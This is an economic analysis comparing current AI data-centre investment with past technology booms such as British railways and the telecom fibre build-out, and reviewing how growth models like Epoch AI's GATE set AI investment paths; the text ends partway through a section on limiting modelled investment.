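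A better method is to choose cases by how they began and then see how they ended. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Robin Greenwood and colleagues that started from industries whose share prices had risen sharply. These industries were more likely to crash afterwards, but their average returns were not necessarily lower, because prices in some of them kept rising. A study of crashes alone would have missed those gains. Elroy Dimson, a finance professor, similarly concluded in a report on long-term market trends that new technologies do not always produce bubbles, and that bubbles do not always lead to poor long-term returns (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles*, 2026).

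The largest booms are the right ones to use for estimating the largest share of output that an economy has ever spent on one technology, but they tend to overstate the typical ramp rate and the chance of a bust. All seven booms in the table also took place in Britain or the United States, which have unusually good records. A smaller country with foreign investors might have spent a higher share of its output.

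### A crash without foolish investors

Share prices can soar and crash even when every investor behaves sensibly. The finance economists Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi explained how in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), which presents one of the models that Wang and Chen review.

In the model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be, and companies try it on a small scale. If it fails, only a few companies suffer, so an investor who owns many different shares can almost ignore the risk. As the technology proves productive, expected profits rise and share prices rise with them. But its success also makes it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on it. A disappointment would then hurt wages and profits throughout the economy, and owning many different shares would no longer protect investors. They therefore demand a higher return for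 holding the technology's shares, which lowers the price they will pay.

Suppose investors expect a share to pay $5 next year and the payments to grow by 2% a year after that. If they require a 7% return, they will pay $5 ÷ (0.07 − 0.02), or $100. Good news about the technology raises next year's expected payment to $8, and the price rises to $160. As the technology spreads through the economy, the expected payment rises again, to $9, but investors now require an 11% return, so the price falls to $9 ÷ (0.11 − 0.02), or $100. The share has lost more than a third of its peak value, even though investors expect higher payments than they did at the peak.

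Pastor and Veronesi tested the model on American railroads from 1830 to 1861 and on internet companies from 1992 to 2005, and found that share prices and their risk moved broadly as it predicts. But these are only two episodes, and market-wide speculation could produce much the same pattern. The model also implies a form of selection bias. Technologies that fail their early trials never spread, so anyone who looks back at the ones that did will see a run of good news that investors could not have predicted.

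The model explains falling share prices better than it explains falling investment. Higher required returns alone cannot explain why so much of the fibre had no customers, although the mistaken forecasts of railway and internet traffic may have been understandable.

### Speculation first, wider use later

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies long waves of technological change, gives speculation a much larger role. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she divides each revolution into two periods of two or three decades. HB Wealth's *Bubbles and Breakthroughs* (2026), a wealth manager's paper on AI, describes the first, the "installation phase", as a time of financial speculation and infrastructure building that often ends in a spectacular crash. In the "deployment phase" that follows, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy as other businesses learn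 to use the network that investors' losses paid for.

Perez compares five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including railways, mass production and information technology, and finds the same sequence in each. Five cases are too few for a statistical test, and historians have some freedom in dating the phases. British railway shares, for example, crashed in the 1830s, the 1840s and the 1860s. A historian can choose the crash that best divides installation from deployment, but an investor at the time could not have known which one it would be.

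Her account fits railways and fibre fairly well. British railways raised most of their capital after the worst crash, and customers eventually used much of the idle fibre. It fits electricity less well, because utility investment peaked as a share of output when electricity was already spreading quickly through homes and factories, and speculation in utility shares peaked several years after that.

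Pastor and Veronesi argue that share prices can fall while expected profits are still rising, whereas Perez sees a crash as a sign that investors have paid for more than the economy can yet use. Dividends help show which explanation fits a particular crash. British railway shares paid far less in the 1850s than investors had hoped, which supports Perez's view of the 1840s. The 1830s are harder to classify, because share prices collapsed but many of the companies later did well.

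Booms can also end for reasons outside both theories. EconoFact gives the example of canals, which railroads made redundant within a few decades. Individual companies can fail while the technology keeps growing, as Netscape did with its web browser in the 1990s. Some build-outs slow because most of the network is finished.

### Why some busts did more damage

The damage from a bust depends partly on how far investment falls. British railway investment fell by £31 million between 1847 and 1850, or about 5% of GDP in 1847. American telecom investment fell by $61 billion between 2000 and 2003, or about 0.6% of GDP in 2000. The British fall was more than eight times as large relative to the economy, so the mild recession of 2001 is weak evidence that a much larger technology bust would also be mild.

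But two busts of similar size can have very different effects. American housing investment in the 2000s peaked at nearly as high a share of GDP as British railway investment in 1847. Households had borrowed most of the money for their homes, and banks and other lenders held much of the debt. The bust led to the worst American recession since the 1930s. British railway shareholders had mostly paid with their own savings, and they bore most of the losses. Many families suffered badly, and Brontë wrote that some were "deprived almost of their daily bread", but the losses did less harm to the banking system.

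Banks magnify losses because they have little capital of their own. A shareholder who invests $100 of savings and loses 10% is $10 poorer. A bank that has lent $100, using $92 of deposits and $8 of its own capital, cannot survive the same loss because it exceeds the bank's capital. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, other banks become reluctant to lend, and businesses unconnected to the boom can no longer borrow. Wang and Chen connect this process with the economists Charles Kindleberger and Hyman Minsky, who argued that easy credit turns enthusiasm for a new technology into a wider financial cycle.

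The crisis of 1873 is the clearest example among the railway booms. Edwards (2026) explains in *The year the bubble burst*, a review of Ahamed's book about the crisis, that gold discoveries in California and Australia had increased the money available for lending in Europe and America. France's reparations to Germany after the war of 1870–71 added more. Lenders financed railways first, then land speculation in Germany and Austria and lavish spending by governments in South America, Turkey and Egypt. When the loans went bad, waves of banks failed and recessions followed. Railways were only part of a much larger lending boom, so surplus track does not explain the whole slump.

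Debt does less damage when the lenders can absorb their losses. Bondholders and equipment suppliers had provided part of the telecom companies' loans, and the banking system survived the bust. Shareholders lost $4.4 trillion as the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by 77% between March 2000 and September 2002, according to *Bubbles and Crashes*, a history of technology speculation. That was more than 40% of a year's GDP, but the recession was mild.

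The state of the rest of the economy also matters. British railway companies were still building heavily in 1848, the year after the financial crisis, which supported employment when other businesses were struggling. At the peak in 1847, they had about twice as many men building lines as there were soldiers in the British Army. Odlyzko mentions a suggestion that this work saved Britain from the revolutions that swept Europe in 1848, though nobody can test that claim.

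In the United States, by contrast, the Depression did far more harm to utility investment than cuts in that investment did to the economy. Utilities cut their yearly spending by $640 million between 1930 and 1933, which accounts for less than 2% of the fall in the country's output over those years. Ahamed describes the 1920s investment surge as a combination of cars, electricity and housing. But utility spending fell at the same time as homebuilding and most other investment, so no industry was growing fast enough to hire the workers the others had laid off.

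## How large is AI investment beside the earlier booms?

American spending on AI data centres has probably matched the telecom boom's peak share of GDP, and its share is rising three to five times as fast as telecom's did. That share is still far below that of British railways in the 1840s. Companies have so far spent only about a tenth of the amount in a widely quoted projection that puts AI above every earlier American infrastructure boom.

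### From 0.6% of GDP in 2022 to 2.4% in 2026

The table gives Wachter and Wachter's figures for the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from 2022 to 2027. It also shows the American part of this worldwide spending, assuming it is 50% to 70% of the total. The 2023 share assumes GDP of about $27.7 trillion.

| Year | Capex of five companies ($ billion) | Share of US GDP (%) | American part only (% of GDP) | Share of US private fixed investment (%) |
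|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6 | 0.3–0.4 | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 150 | 0.5 | 0.3–0.4 | – |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8 | 0.4–0.5 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2 | 0.6–0.9 | 7.1 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4 | 1.2–1.7 | 13.7 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4 | 1.7–2.4 | 19.2 |

The companies have raised their plans for 2026 since Wachter and Wachter collected these forecasts. Van Nieuwerburgh projected in September that the same five would spend more than $800 billion. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Adding the earlier forecast of $65 billion for Oracle gives $805 billion.

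The higher total barely changes the share of GDP, because GDP is also higher than Wachter and Wachter assumed. With their 2026 figure of $31.5 trillion, the share would be nearly 2.6%. *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the economist Jason Furman (2026), implies a GDP of $33–34 trillion, which brings the share back to 2.4%.

The 2027 figure is much less certain. No company had issued formal guidance for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated each company's spending from contracts, leases and sales forecasts. As of March 2026, for example, Microsoft had signed leases worth $196.6 billion that had not yet started, up from $92.7 billion nine months earlier. Such contracts are firmer commitments than the railway prospectuses of 1845, but some of Microsoft's leases don't begin until 2031.

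The companies also report their spending differently. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so the table's 2025 figures exclude their spending in the second half of that year. This may be why Van Nieuwerburgh puts the five companies' 2025 total at more than $400 billion, compared with $381 billion in the table. Microsoft counts some leased equipment as capex, while Amazon and Alphabet report only what they buy. Oracle's figure excludes chips that its customers supply.

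### Faster than telecom, slower than the Railway Mania

The five companies' capex was flat in 2023 and then took off. Their ramp rate since then is:

(2.4 − 0.5) ÷ (2026 − 2023) = 1.9 ÷ 3 = 0.6 percentage points a year

Counting only the American part lowers the rate to between 0.3 and 0.4 points a year. That is about three times the rate for telecom companies in the late 1990s and twice the rate for electric utilities in the early 1920s. It is close to the rate for British railways in the 1830s, but less than a fifth of their 2.1 points a year in the 1840s.

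In its best year, AI investment looks faster-growing than telecom, utilities or housing, but slower than British railways. If the 2026 forecasts are right, the American AI share will rise by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points that year. The largest one-year rises were 0.2 points for telecom, 0.3 for utilities and 0.5 for housing. The British railway share rose by 2.8 points in 1846.

Some of the increase in spending reflects higher prices rather than more equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that prices have risen for things that data centres need, such as memory chips. But chips also keep improving, and Epoch AI notes that investment in computers has therefore grown faster after adjusting for quality than it has in dollars. Construction investment has grown more slowly after adjusting for prices than it has in dollars, because building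 costs have risen.

The table's last column overstates AI's share of investment because it includes spending abroad. Without that spending, the 2026 share falls from 14% to between 7% and 10%, compared with a tenth for telecom and cable companies in 2000. The two shares also use different totals, because AI's is measured against private fixed investment, which includes housing, and telecom's against business investment only. On any of these measures, AI's share is far below that of British railways, which accounted for half of all investment in 1847.

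### Counting data centres inside the United States

National statistics leave out spending abroad and have no separate category for AI equipment. They group servers full of AI chips with office computers, so Epoch AI estimates AI investment by counting only computer investment above its earlier trend. Its researchers compared this estimate with imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers, and found that all three had grown closely together since mid-2023.

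Epoch AI estimates networking separately because the official figure for communications equipment also includes ordinary telecom gear. It starts with Arista, which makes switches that connect servers and had 19% of the world market for one common type of data-centre switch in late 2025. That implies a world market of about $36 billion a year. If 70% of that is American, the US market is $25 billion, less than 0.1% of GDP. Epoch AI then adds a type of Nvidia switch that this figure excludes. An error in the networking estimate therefore matters much less than an error in the trend for computers.

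Furman applies a similar method to official figures for computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction. Total spending on the three is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Spending above the 2015–2022 trend was 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026 and was on course to reach 1.6% by the end of the year.

Furman's 2.5% and Wachter and Wachter's 2.4% are close, but they cover different spending. Furman's total includes ordinary office computers, while theirs includes spending abroad and projects unrelated to AI. Furman's 1.3% is the better estimate of American AI spending, and it falls within the range of 1.2% to 1.7% for the American part of the five companies' capex.

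By Furman's measure, above-trend spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP in a little over two years, rising about 0.6 points a year. This is faster than the 0.3 to 0.4 points a year calculated from company accounts, mostly because the starting dates differ. Measured from 2024, the five companies' US capital spending rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points of GDP a year.

Furman also uses the 2.5% total to conclude that the build-out has already surpassed the telecom boom. That comparison overstates AI's relative size, because a matching total would include all the computers and communications equipment that American businesses bought in 2000. Comparing increases is fairer. AI spending has risen 1.3 percentage points above its trend, nearly three times the 0.47 points that telecom companies' capex gained between 1996 and 2000.

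### Why GDP has risen by only 0.3%

Furman estimates the build-out has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. He assumes the United States imports close to 90% of the additional computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of what goes into construction, or 75% overall. That leaves a quarter of the 1.3%, or about 0.3%, to count toward US GDP.

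The estimate comes from FRB/US, a Federal Reserve forecasting model. In the model, the extra spending creates some jobs and income, but the Fed responds by raising interest rates, which reduces housing and other investment. If above-trend spending levelled off at 1.6% of GDP, the gain would reach about 0.45% by the end of 2028. Furman leaves out any productivity gains from using AI and points out that this is just one model.

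British railway companies in the 1840s bought most of their bricks, iron and labour at home, so each pound they spent added more to domestic output than each dollar American companies spend on AI. Imports may also have helped American companies build faster, because they could buy from chip factories that already existed in Asia. An economy that had to make all its own equipment would have needed to expand its factories first.

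A single country can import some of what it invests in, but the world as a whole cannot, so the American ramp rate may be a poor guide for a global model such as *GATE*. The five companies' worldwide capex was less than 0.4% of GWP in 2025 and will be roughly 0.7% in 2026, a gain of about a third of a percentage point in a year. It started from a much lower level as a share of GWP than as a share of US GDP.

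Other American investment has shrunk during the AI boom. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. After adjusting for costs, construction of non-residential buildings such as factories, offices and warehouses, excluding data centres and power, fell by 13% in a year. AI may have caused part of this by pushing up interest rates and costs, but Furman's figures do not separate its effect from other causes. In Britain, by contrast, investment outside the railways grew during the railway boom.

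### From $8.2 trillion to $10.3 trillion

The largest estimates of AI investment are projections. In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh projected American data-centre investment of $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year. By September, the projection had risen to $10.3 trillion, or 3.63% of GDP a year, for 2025 to 2032.

In the March calculation, a data-centre campus that draws 200 megawatts cost about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Announced and planned projects could add as much as 200 gigawatts, a thousand times that capacity, for a total of $8.2 trillion, or about $1 trillion a year over eight years. GDP would average around $36.5 trillion over the same years if it grew by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, so the spending would equal 2.8% of GDP.

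The September version counts more spending but has less capacity opening by 2032. It has 183 gigawatts opening by then and another 118 opening later, and it includes what companies spend by 2032 on those later projects. It also assumes that the cost per gigawatt rises by 4% a year. Van Nieuwerburgh explained this in an interview for Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), which 许 published in Chinese translation in *史上最大投资潮！*.

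The table shows roughly how much each change adds, assuming companies build the 183 gigawatts at an even pace. The last step is what remains after the others.

| Calculation | Total ($ trillion) |
|---|---|
| 200 gigawatts at $41 billion each (March) | 8.2 |
| 183 gigawatts at the same cost | 7.5 |
| The same, with costs rising 4% a year | 8.6 |
| The same, plus spending by 2032 on later projects (September) | 10.3 |

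If companies build more of the capacity near the end of the period, rising costs account for more of the increase and the later projects account for less. Assuming slower GDP growth also raises spending as a share of GDP slightly. With 5% growth, as assumed in March, $10.3 trillion would be about 3.5% of GDP a year. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that even strong AI-driven growth would lower the share only to about 3%.

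The newer projection assumes that companies will never complete 226.9 gigawatts of planned capacity, or 43% of the total, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). British railway companies abandoned a similar share, half of their authorised mileage, after the 1840s.

Even so, the remaining 183 gigawatts would be an enormous amount to build. In March the country had about 50 gigawatts of data centres and another 36 under construction, so companies would have to add the equivalent of nearly half the existing stock every year. The cost per gigawatt is uncertain too. The March calculation applied the cost of AI campuses to all the planned capacity, which overstates the total if some of it is for cheaper, ordinary cloud computing. But it left out the cost of replacing chips, and many of those installed in the first few years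 would need replacing by 2032.

### Does AI exceed every earlier boom?

Van Nieuwerburgh claims that projected AI investment would be larger, relative to the economy, than the American canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecom booms. The averages for the earlier booms also changed between the two versions, and the newer averages come from the interview and EconoTimes.

| Boom | Average share, March (% of GDP) | Average share, autumn (% of GDP) |
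|---|---|---|
| Canals | – | 0.66 |
| Railroads | 2.4 (1865–1890) | 2.24 (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1 (1905–1925) | 0.5 |
| Interstate highways | 1.6 (1956–1973) | 1.1 |
| Telecom and fibre | 0.8 (1996–2003) | 1.10 (1996–2003) |
| AI, projected for 2025–2032 | 2.8 | 3.63 |

The new electrification figure is an improvement because it agrees with Ulmer's estimates of what utilities spent. The new telecom figure is harder to accept because it is an average, yet it nearly equals the peak share in Brogan's series, so it must include other spending. Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledged in the interview that the historical estimates are not all on the same basis and that the railroad figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

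None of these corrections would bring canals, electrification, highways or telecom close to AI's 3.63%. Only railroads might come close, depending on the years chosen. The railroad average covers 21 years, including the slump after 1873, while the AI average covers eight years of expansion with no bust. A fairer comparison would use the eight years when railroad investment was highest as a share of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh says that it exceeded 4% in some years. If the highest eight averaged 3.5%, the other thirteen would have averaged about 1.5%, which is plausible. AI's lead would then almost disappear, even without counting locomotives.

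Railroad investment also adds up to a larger cumulative share of GDP, averaging 2.24% over 21 years for a total of 47%, compared with 29% for the AI projection. The claim holds only for American infrastructure. British railway investment averaged 5.0% of GDP from 1845 to 1849, and American housing investment reached 6.6% in the 2000s.

The comparison also sets what companies spent on railroads against what companies may spend on AI. Based on the estimates for the American part of the five companies' capex, AI investment's shares of GDP in 2025 and 2026 add up to about 2 or 2.5%. To average 3.63% over all eight years, the share would have to average about 4.4% from 2027 to 2032, which is within the 4% to 6% range of estimates for the railroads' peak year. If it rose in equal steps from about 1.5% in 2026, it would gain more than 0.8 points every year and reach about 6.5% in 2032. The share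 for British railways rose faster than that in the 1840s, but only for three years.

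## How do growth models decide how fast AI investment rises?

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, calculates how much AI investment would make people best off over the long run, rather than extrapolating from past spending. Its result for 2025 was about a quarter of world output. Wachter and Wachter instead take companies' spending as given and calculate how much more productive AI must have become to justify it. Earlier forecasters mostly chose a spending limit themselves, often with projects such as the Apollo programme in mind.

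### One planner, five uses for output

In *GATE*, a single imaginary decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, chooses how much the world saves and invests. In a real economy, millions of people and companies make these choices separately. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, computing hardware, research on better chips, and research on better software. The planner also divides the available computing between training new AI systems and running existing ones.

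The aim is to maximise people's total welfare from consumption over time. Two settings determine how much the future counts. Welfare counts for about 5% less with each year of delay, and an extra dollar is worth less to people who already consume a lot. By default, someone whose consumption has doubled benefits only about 37% as much from another dollar as before.

A computer has to search for the best plan because no formula gives it directly. It starts with a guess that covers every year for more than a century, then adjusts the guess until further changes hardly improve total welfare. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much computing it will take to automate each task.

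The planner has some reasons to wait. Chips improve, so at first a dollar buys about 27.5% more computing with each year of delay, and the existing stock depreciates by 30% a year. But waiting also delays a very large potential gain. Potlogea and Ho note that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and that AI would capture much of this under full automation. If full automation were ten years away and worth $50 trillion a year, getting it one year sooner would be worth about $31 trillion today, at a discount rate of 5% a year. If consumption had doubled by then, the value would fall to about $11 trillion, still far more than companies spend on AI.

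In the model, the planner can spend any share of output on AI, as long as the five uses together do not exceed total output.

### The cost of adding chips quickly

The main brake on AI investment is the adjustment cost, a premium that reflects bottlenecks in chip factories and their suppliers. The total cost of a year's new chips is:

total cost = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × H × I ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

Q is the existing stock of computing, H is the computing a dollar buys, and I is what the new chips would cost without friction. The timescale a is 2 years by default. The exponent χ, which controls how steeply the premium rises, is 4.

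H × I ÷ Q is the year's additions as a fraction of the existing stock. If x stands for that fraction, the average cost at the default settings, as a multiple of the frictionless cost, is:

average cost = [(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] ÷ 8x

When a year's additions equal half the existing stock, the cost is (2⁴ − 1) ÷ 4 = 3.75 times the frictionless cost. When they equal the whole stock, it is (3⁴ − 1) ÷ 8 = 10 times. The table shows this multiple for the paper's range of plausible exponents.

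| Year's additions (% of existing stock) | Exponent 3 | Exponent 4 (default) | Exponent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 3.75 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 200 | 10 | 39 | 156 |

With depreciation of 30% a year, the world has to add 30% just to keep its stock of chips steady. Under the default formula, this costs 2.3 times as much as it would without frictions. That seems too high, because an industry that regularly replaces 30% of the world's chips would already have the factories to make them.

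The paper's table of settings illustrates the timescale with a milder case, in which the exponent is 2 and the timescale is one year. According to the table, adjustment costs consume about 70% of investment when a year's spending equals the value of the existing stock. The formula gives a loss of about 27%, with the other 73% turning into chips, so the table may mistakenly list the share kept as the share lost.

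Steep costs limit the number of chips much more than they limit spending. If the world's existing chips would cost $300 billion at the frictionless price, spending $200 billion in a year would add 29% to the stock, while spending $25 trillion would add about 204%. The planner would pay 125 times as much for seven times as many new chips. In the model, the whole premium over the frictionless price is output that nobody can consume, whereas in a real shortage part of it would become profit that chipmakers could spend on something else.

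The adjustment cost also depends on how fast the stock of chips grows, rather than how fast spending grows. Many central banks instead use models that make it costly to change investment from one year to the next, which directly slows the rise in investment. Without such a cost, the planner can jump to a very high investment share in the first year.

### A quarter of world output in 2025

In Potlogea and Ho's default simulation, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24% of world GDP. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* explains that the spending comes before AI produces much value because the planner anticipates the gains from automation and moves resources out of ordinary capital. It says investment in computing alone could exceed 10% of world GDP, around 50 times the level at the time. The 24% figure covers all AI investment.

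One of the model's optional additions makes the planner more cautious by representing research spillovers, the benefits of a discovery that go to people other than the company that paid for it. Potlogea and Ho set it so that the planner treats research spending as only a tenth as effective as it really is. This barely changed the model's investment in 2025. But the setting affects only research, and companies may also fail to capture the benefits of the chips they buy, because competition passes much of the gain on to customers.

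Uncertainty about how much AI can automate makes a bigger difference. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, and a 50% chance that it could eventually automate all of them. With this uncertainty and the research spillovers included, the planner's AI investment in 2025 fell to about 15% of GWP, which is still around 40 times what the five largest American spenders actually invested.

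Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes more than a fifth of yearly output going into AI even when the planner is uncertain. This is compatible with the 15% figure if the share rises after the first year or the simulations used different settings.

Potlogea and Ho offer several other explanations for the gap between the model and reality. Investors may expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits heavily. They may also doubt that robots can do physical work cheaply, or be reluctant to act on a future that looks very different from the present. Finally, the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

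Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, though they add that AI's possible harms count against this. The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the model. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's forecast of 23% world economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and that growth depends on the same huge investments. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns and are not its own forecasts. The $25 trillion is best understood as what a well-informed world government might spend if the model's assumptions were true.

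### Few of the settings come from past booms

*GATE* bases the two-year adjustment-cost timescale on a study of 635 chip-factory projects between 1990 and 2020, which typically took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The one-year timescale for ordinary capital is based loosely on estimates that include British data for 1970 to 2000. Neither timescale comes from railways, electrification or telecom. Depreciation of 30% a year comes from the failure rate of graphics chips in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019.

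The exponent has the weakest support. Epoch AI's researchers chose 4 because they thought chip production would be harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which they use an exponent of 2. Their reasoning is sensible, but no data set determines the number. The factory study can't be used to estimate it, because that study measures how long one factory takes to build, while the exponent should reflect what happens to costs when many companies build at once. As the table shows, increasing the exponent from 3 to 5 raises the cost of doubling the stock (before depreciation) from 4.3 to 24 times the frictionless cost.

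The economist Ben Golub raised a related concern in a review that Epoch AI published. He was favourable overall, especially about how the model separates better software, which improves every existing chip, from better hardware, which improves only new ones. But he called some of the cost assumptions controversial and asked for clearer justification of the formulas, particularly for capital adjustment costs. He also wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and other "wedges" between what is best for society and what companies choose.

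Such wedges could raise or lower investment. Golub noted that companies might overinvest in the short run if they expected the winner to take most of the market. In a podcast, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economist Seth Benzell worried that competing labs would duplicate one another's training, and suggested dividing the model's training figures by five to allow for this. Andrey Fradkin, also an economist, guessed that the larger problem was companies investing too little because they could not capture all the benefits.

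Benzell objected mainly to the planner's saving decision. He would let the user set the saving rate directly, because governments can change national saving by running deficits. Automation would also shift income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. A single planner with fixed preferences can't represent that shift. Fradkin felt less strongly about this and noted that many respected growth models use a single representative household.

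### Working backwards from investment

Wachter and Wachter start with the five companies' actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027, which totals $2.45 trillion, and assume it will at least break even. Their model then gives the smallest jump in AI productivity that would justify that spending, rather than how much the world should invest.

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector, each additional dollar of capital produces less than the one before. AI companies keep investing until another dollar of capital produces just enough to cover the 15% annual return investors require plus 25% depreciation. If productivity suddenly doubles, companies want to double their capital, which would bring the return back down to that level. The increase in capital therefore shows how much companies believe productivity has jumped.

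The companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the 25% of their capital that wore out, they owned $620 billion of capital in total. For simplicity, Wachter and Wachter assume that all the expansion happens in the first year and that spending in the next three years only replaces depreciation. The table shows how a 2.7-fold jump accounts for the total.

| Use of the money, 2024–2027 | $ billion |
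|---|---|
| Replacing worn-out capital in the first year | 155 |
| Expanding the stock from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion | 1,047 |
| Replacing worn-out capital over the next three years | 1,250 |
| Total | 2,452 |

The actual spending comes much later than this, with almost half of it in 2027, so less of it has time to depreciate. Applying the same 25% rate to each year's spending gives a stock of about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027, which is 3.5 times the starting level. On that basis, companies would need to believe in a 3.5-fold jump. Wachter and Wachter also note that later investment would raise their estimate. The figure ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

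The result measures managers' beliefs, which could be mistaken, as Wachter and Wachter say they were in the fibre boom. They also discuss winner-takes-all races, in which companies expect market shares that add up to more than 100% and invest accordingly. In either case the arithmetic would still hold, but the true productivity gain would be smaller than 2.7-fold.

The basic version of the model has no adjustment costs. Wachter and Wachter found that the AI boom does not fit economists' usual assumption that these costs rise with the square of investment. After a single productivity jump, a company with such costs invests most at first, when it is furthest from its target, and then slows down. The five companies' spending has instead accelerated. British railway investment also accelerated in the 1840s, partly because construction lagged behind Parliament's approvals. Delays in obtaining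 chips and electricity, or a series of smaller productivity gains, could likewise cause spending to accelerate today.

For 2029 onwards, Wachter and Wachter use a simple rule in which companies close a third of the gap between their actual and desired capital each year. A company that is $900 billion short would add $300 billion in the first year, $200 billion in the second and $133 billion in the third, on top of replacing what wears out. This rule smooths investment, but investment still slows after each jump, so the rule does not explain the acceleration.

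The model also allows for up to two more productivity jumps, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance. If neither occurs, AI investment eventually settles at $441 billion a year, enough to maintain the stock. That is 60% below the $1.09 trillion estimated for 2027, a fall about as large as those after the British railway and American telecom booms. Investment falls this far even though the original productivity jump was real. If both jumps occur, investment settles at $3.2 trillion a year.

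To put these productivity gains in context, Wachter and Wachter look to American railroads, which they regard as the closest precedent because the network kept growing long after the early booms, from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Railroads later abandoned more than 60% of that mileage, mostly because of competition from cars and highways. American GDP per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, similar to the 2.7-fold AI jump. But the AI figure applies to one small sector and on its own would raise GDP by only about 5% by 2030. The comparison also concerns output and miles of track, so it offers little evidence about how quickly investment can rise.

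### Limits based on Apollo and the railways

Before these models, AI forecasters usually chose the spending path themselves. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of US GDP. Past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project made a limit of that size seem reasonable. On these assumptions, spending would reach the limit in the early 2040s. The limit applies to a single training run, so it can't be compared directly with total AI investment. *GATE* takes its default for the computing needed to automate everything from Cotra's report.

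Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, modelled the whole economy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, spending on chips and research grows faster after a "wake-up", when investors recognise how valuable AI could be, until it reaches a ceiling. Because the user sets the growth rates and ceilings, the investment path is easy to inspect and change, but the model can't explain why investors would choose it.

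Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made more use of past booms in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He forecast that total AI investment could reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3% of US GDP. To show this was possible, he noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at about 0.4% of GDP, and that British railway investment from 1841 to 1850 totalled about 40% of GDP. His forecast has held up well so far, since Wachter and Wachter's estimate for the five companies in 2027 is $1.09 trillion.

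Aschenbrenner's railway figure is a total for a decade, equal to about 4% of GDP a year. It appears to be the decade's spending divided by GDP near the start of the decade. Adding up each year's share of GDP instead gives a little over 30%, or about 3% a year, which still supports his argument. He also cited China, which has invested more than 40% of its GDP for two decades, but that figure covers all investment, so it is a poor guide to how much one industry can absorb.

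According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, its researchers also estimated the size of a possible national AI project from the share of the economy that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. They concluded that such a project could pay for a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

The choice of precedent largely determines such limits. British railways in 1847 took about 18 times as large a share of GDP as Apollo did at its peak. Governments paid for Apollo and the Manhattan Project to achieve particular goals and had little reason to spend more than those goals required. Railway investors expected to profit from each new line, so they kept investing as long as they believed the returns would be high.

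## What changes in a model if investment follows the historical record?

In the default simulation of *GATE*, AI investment jumps to about a quarter of world output in the first year. A modeller can bring the simulation closer to past booms by adding a ceiling on the investment share, a limit on how much the share can rise each year, or a yearly chance of a bust. Even with limits loose enough to allow a boom like Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, the immediate surge disappears and later milestones arrive years later than in the default simulation, although computing power still grows quickly.

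The calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts. They leave out adjustment costs and use GATE's starting values for how fast chips improve and wear out.

### Three ways to limit investment

If s is the investment share, the rules are:

ceiling: s this year ≤ M

yearly limit: s this year ≤ s last year + R

bust: with probability p, s this year = (1 − d) × s last year

Setting a ceiling, M, means assuming that no economy will put more than that share of its output into one technology. The obvious value is about 7%, the share that Britain invested in railways in 1847. The telecom boom's peak of about 1.2% would be a poor choice because American AI spending has probably already reached it.

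A yearly limit, R, assumes that the difficulty is moving workers, materials and savings quickly. British railways again had the fastest known ramp rate, at 2.1 percentage points a year between 1844 and 1847. That rate would be a generous limit for a world model, because reaching it would require every large economy to match Britain's pace at the same time.

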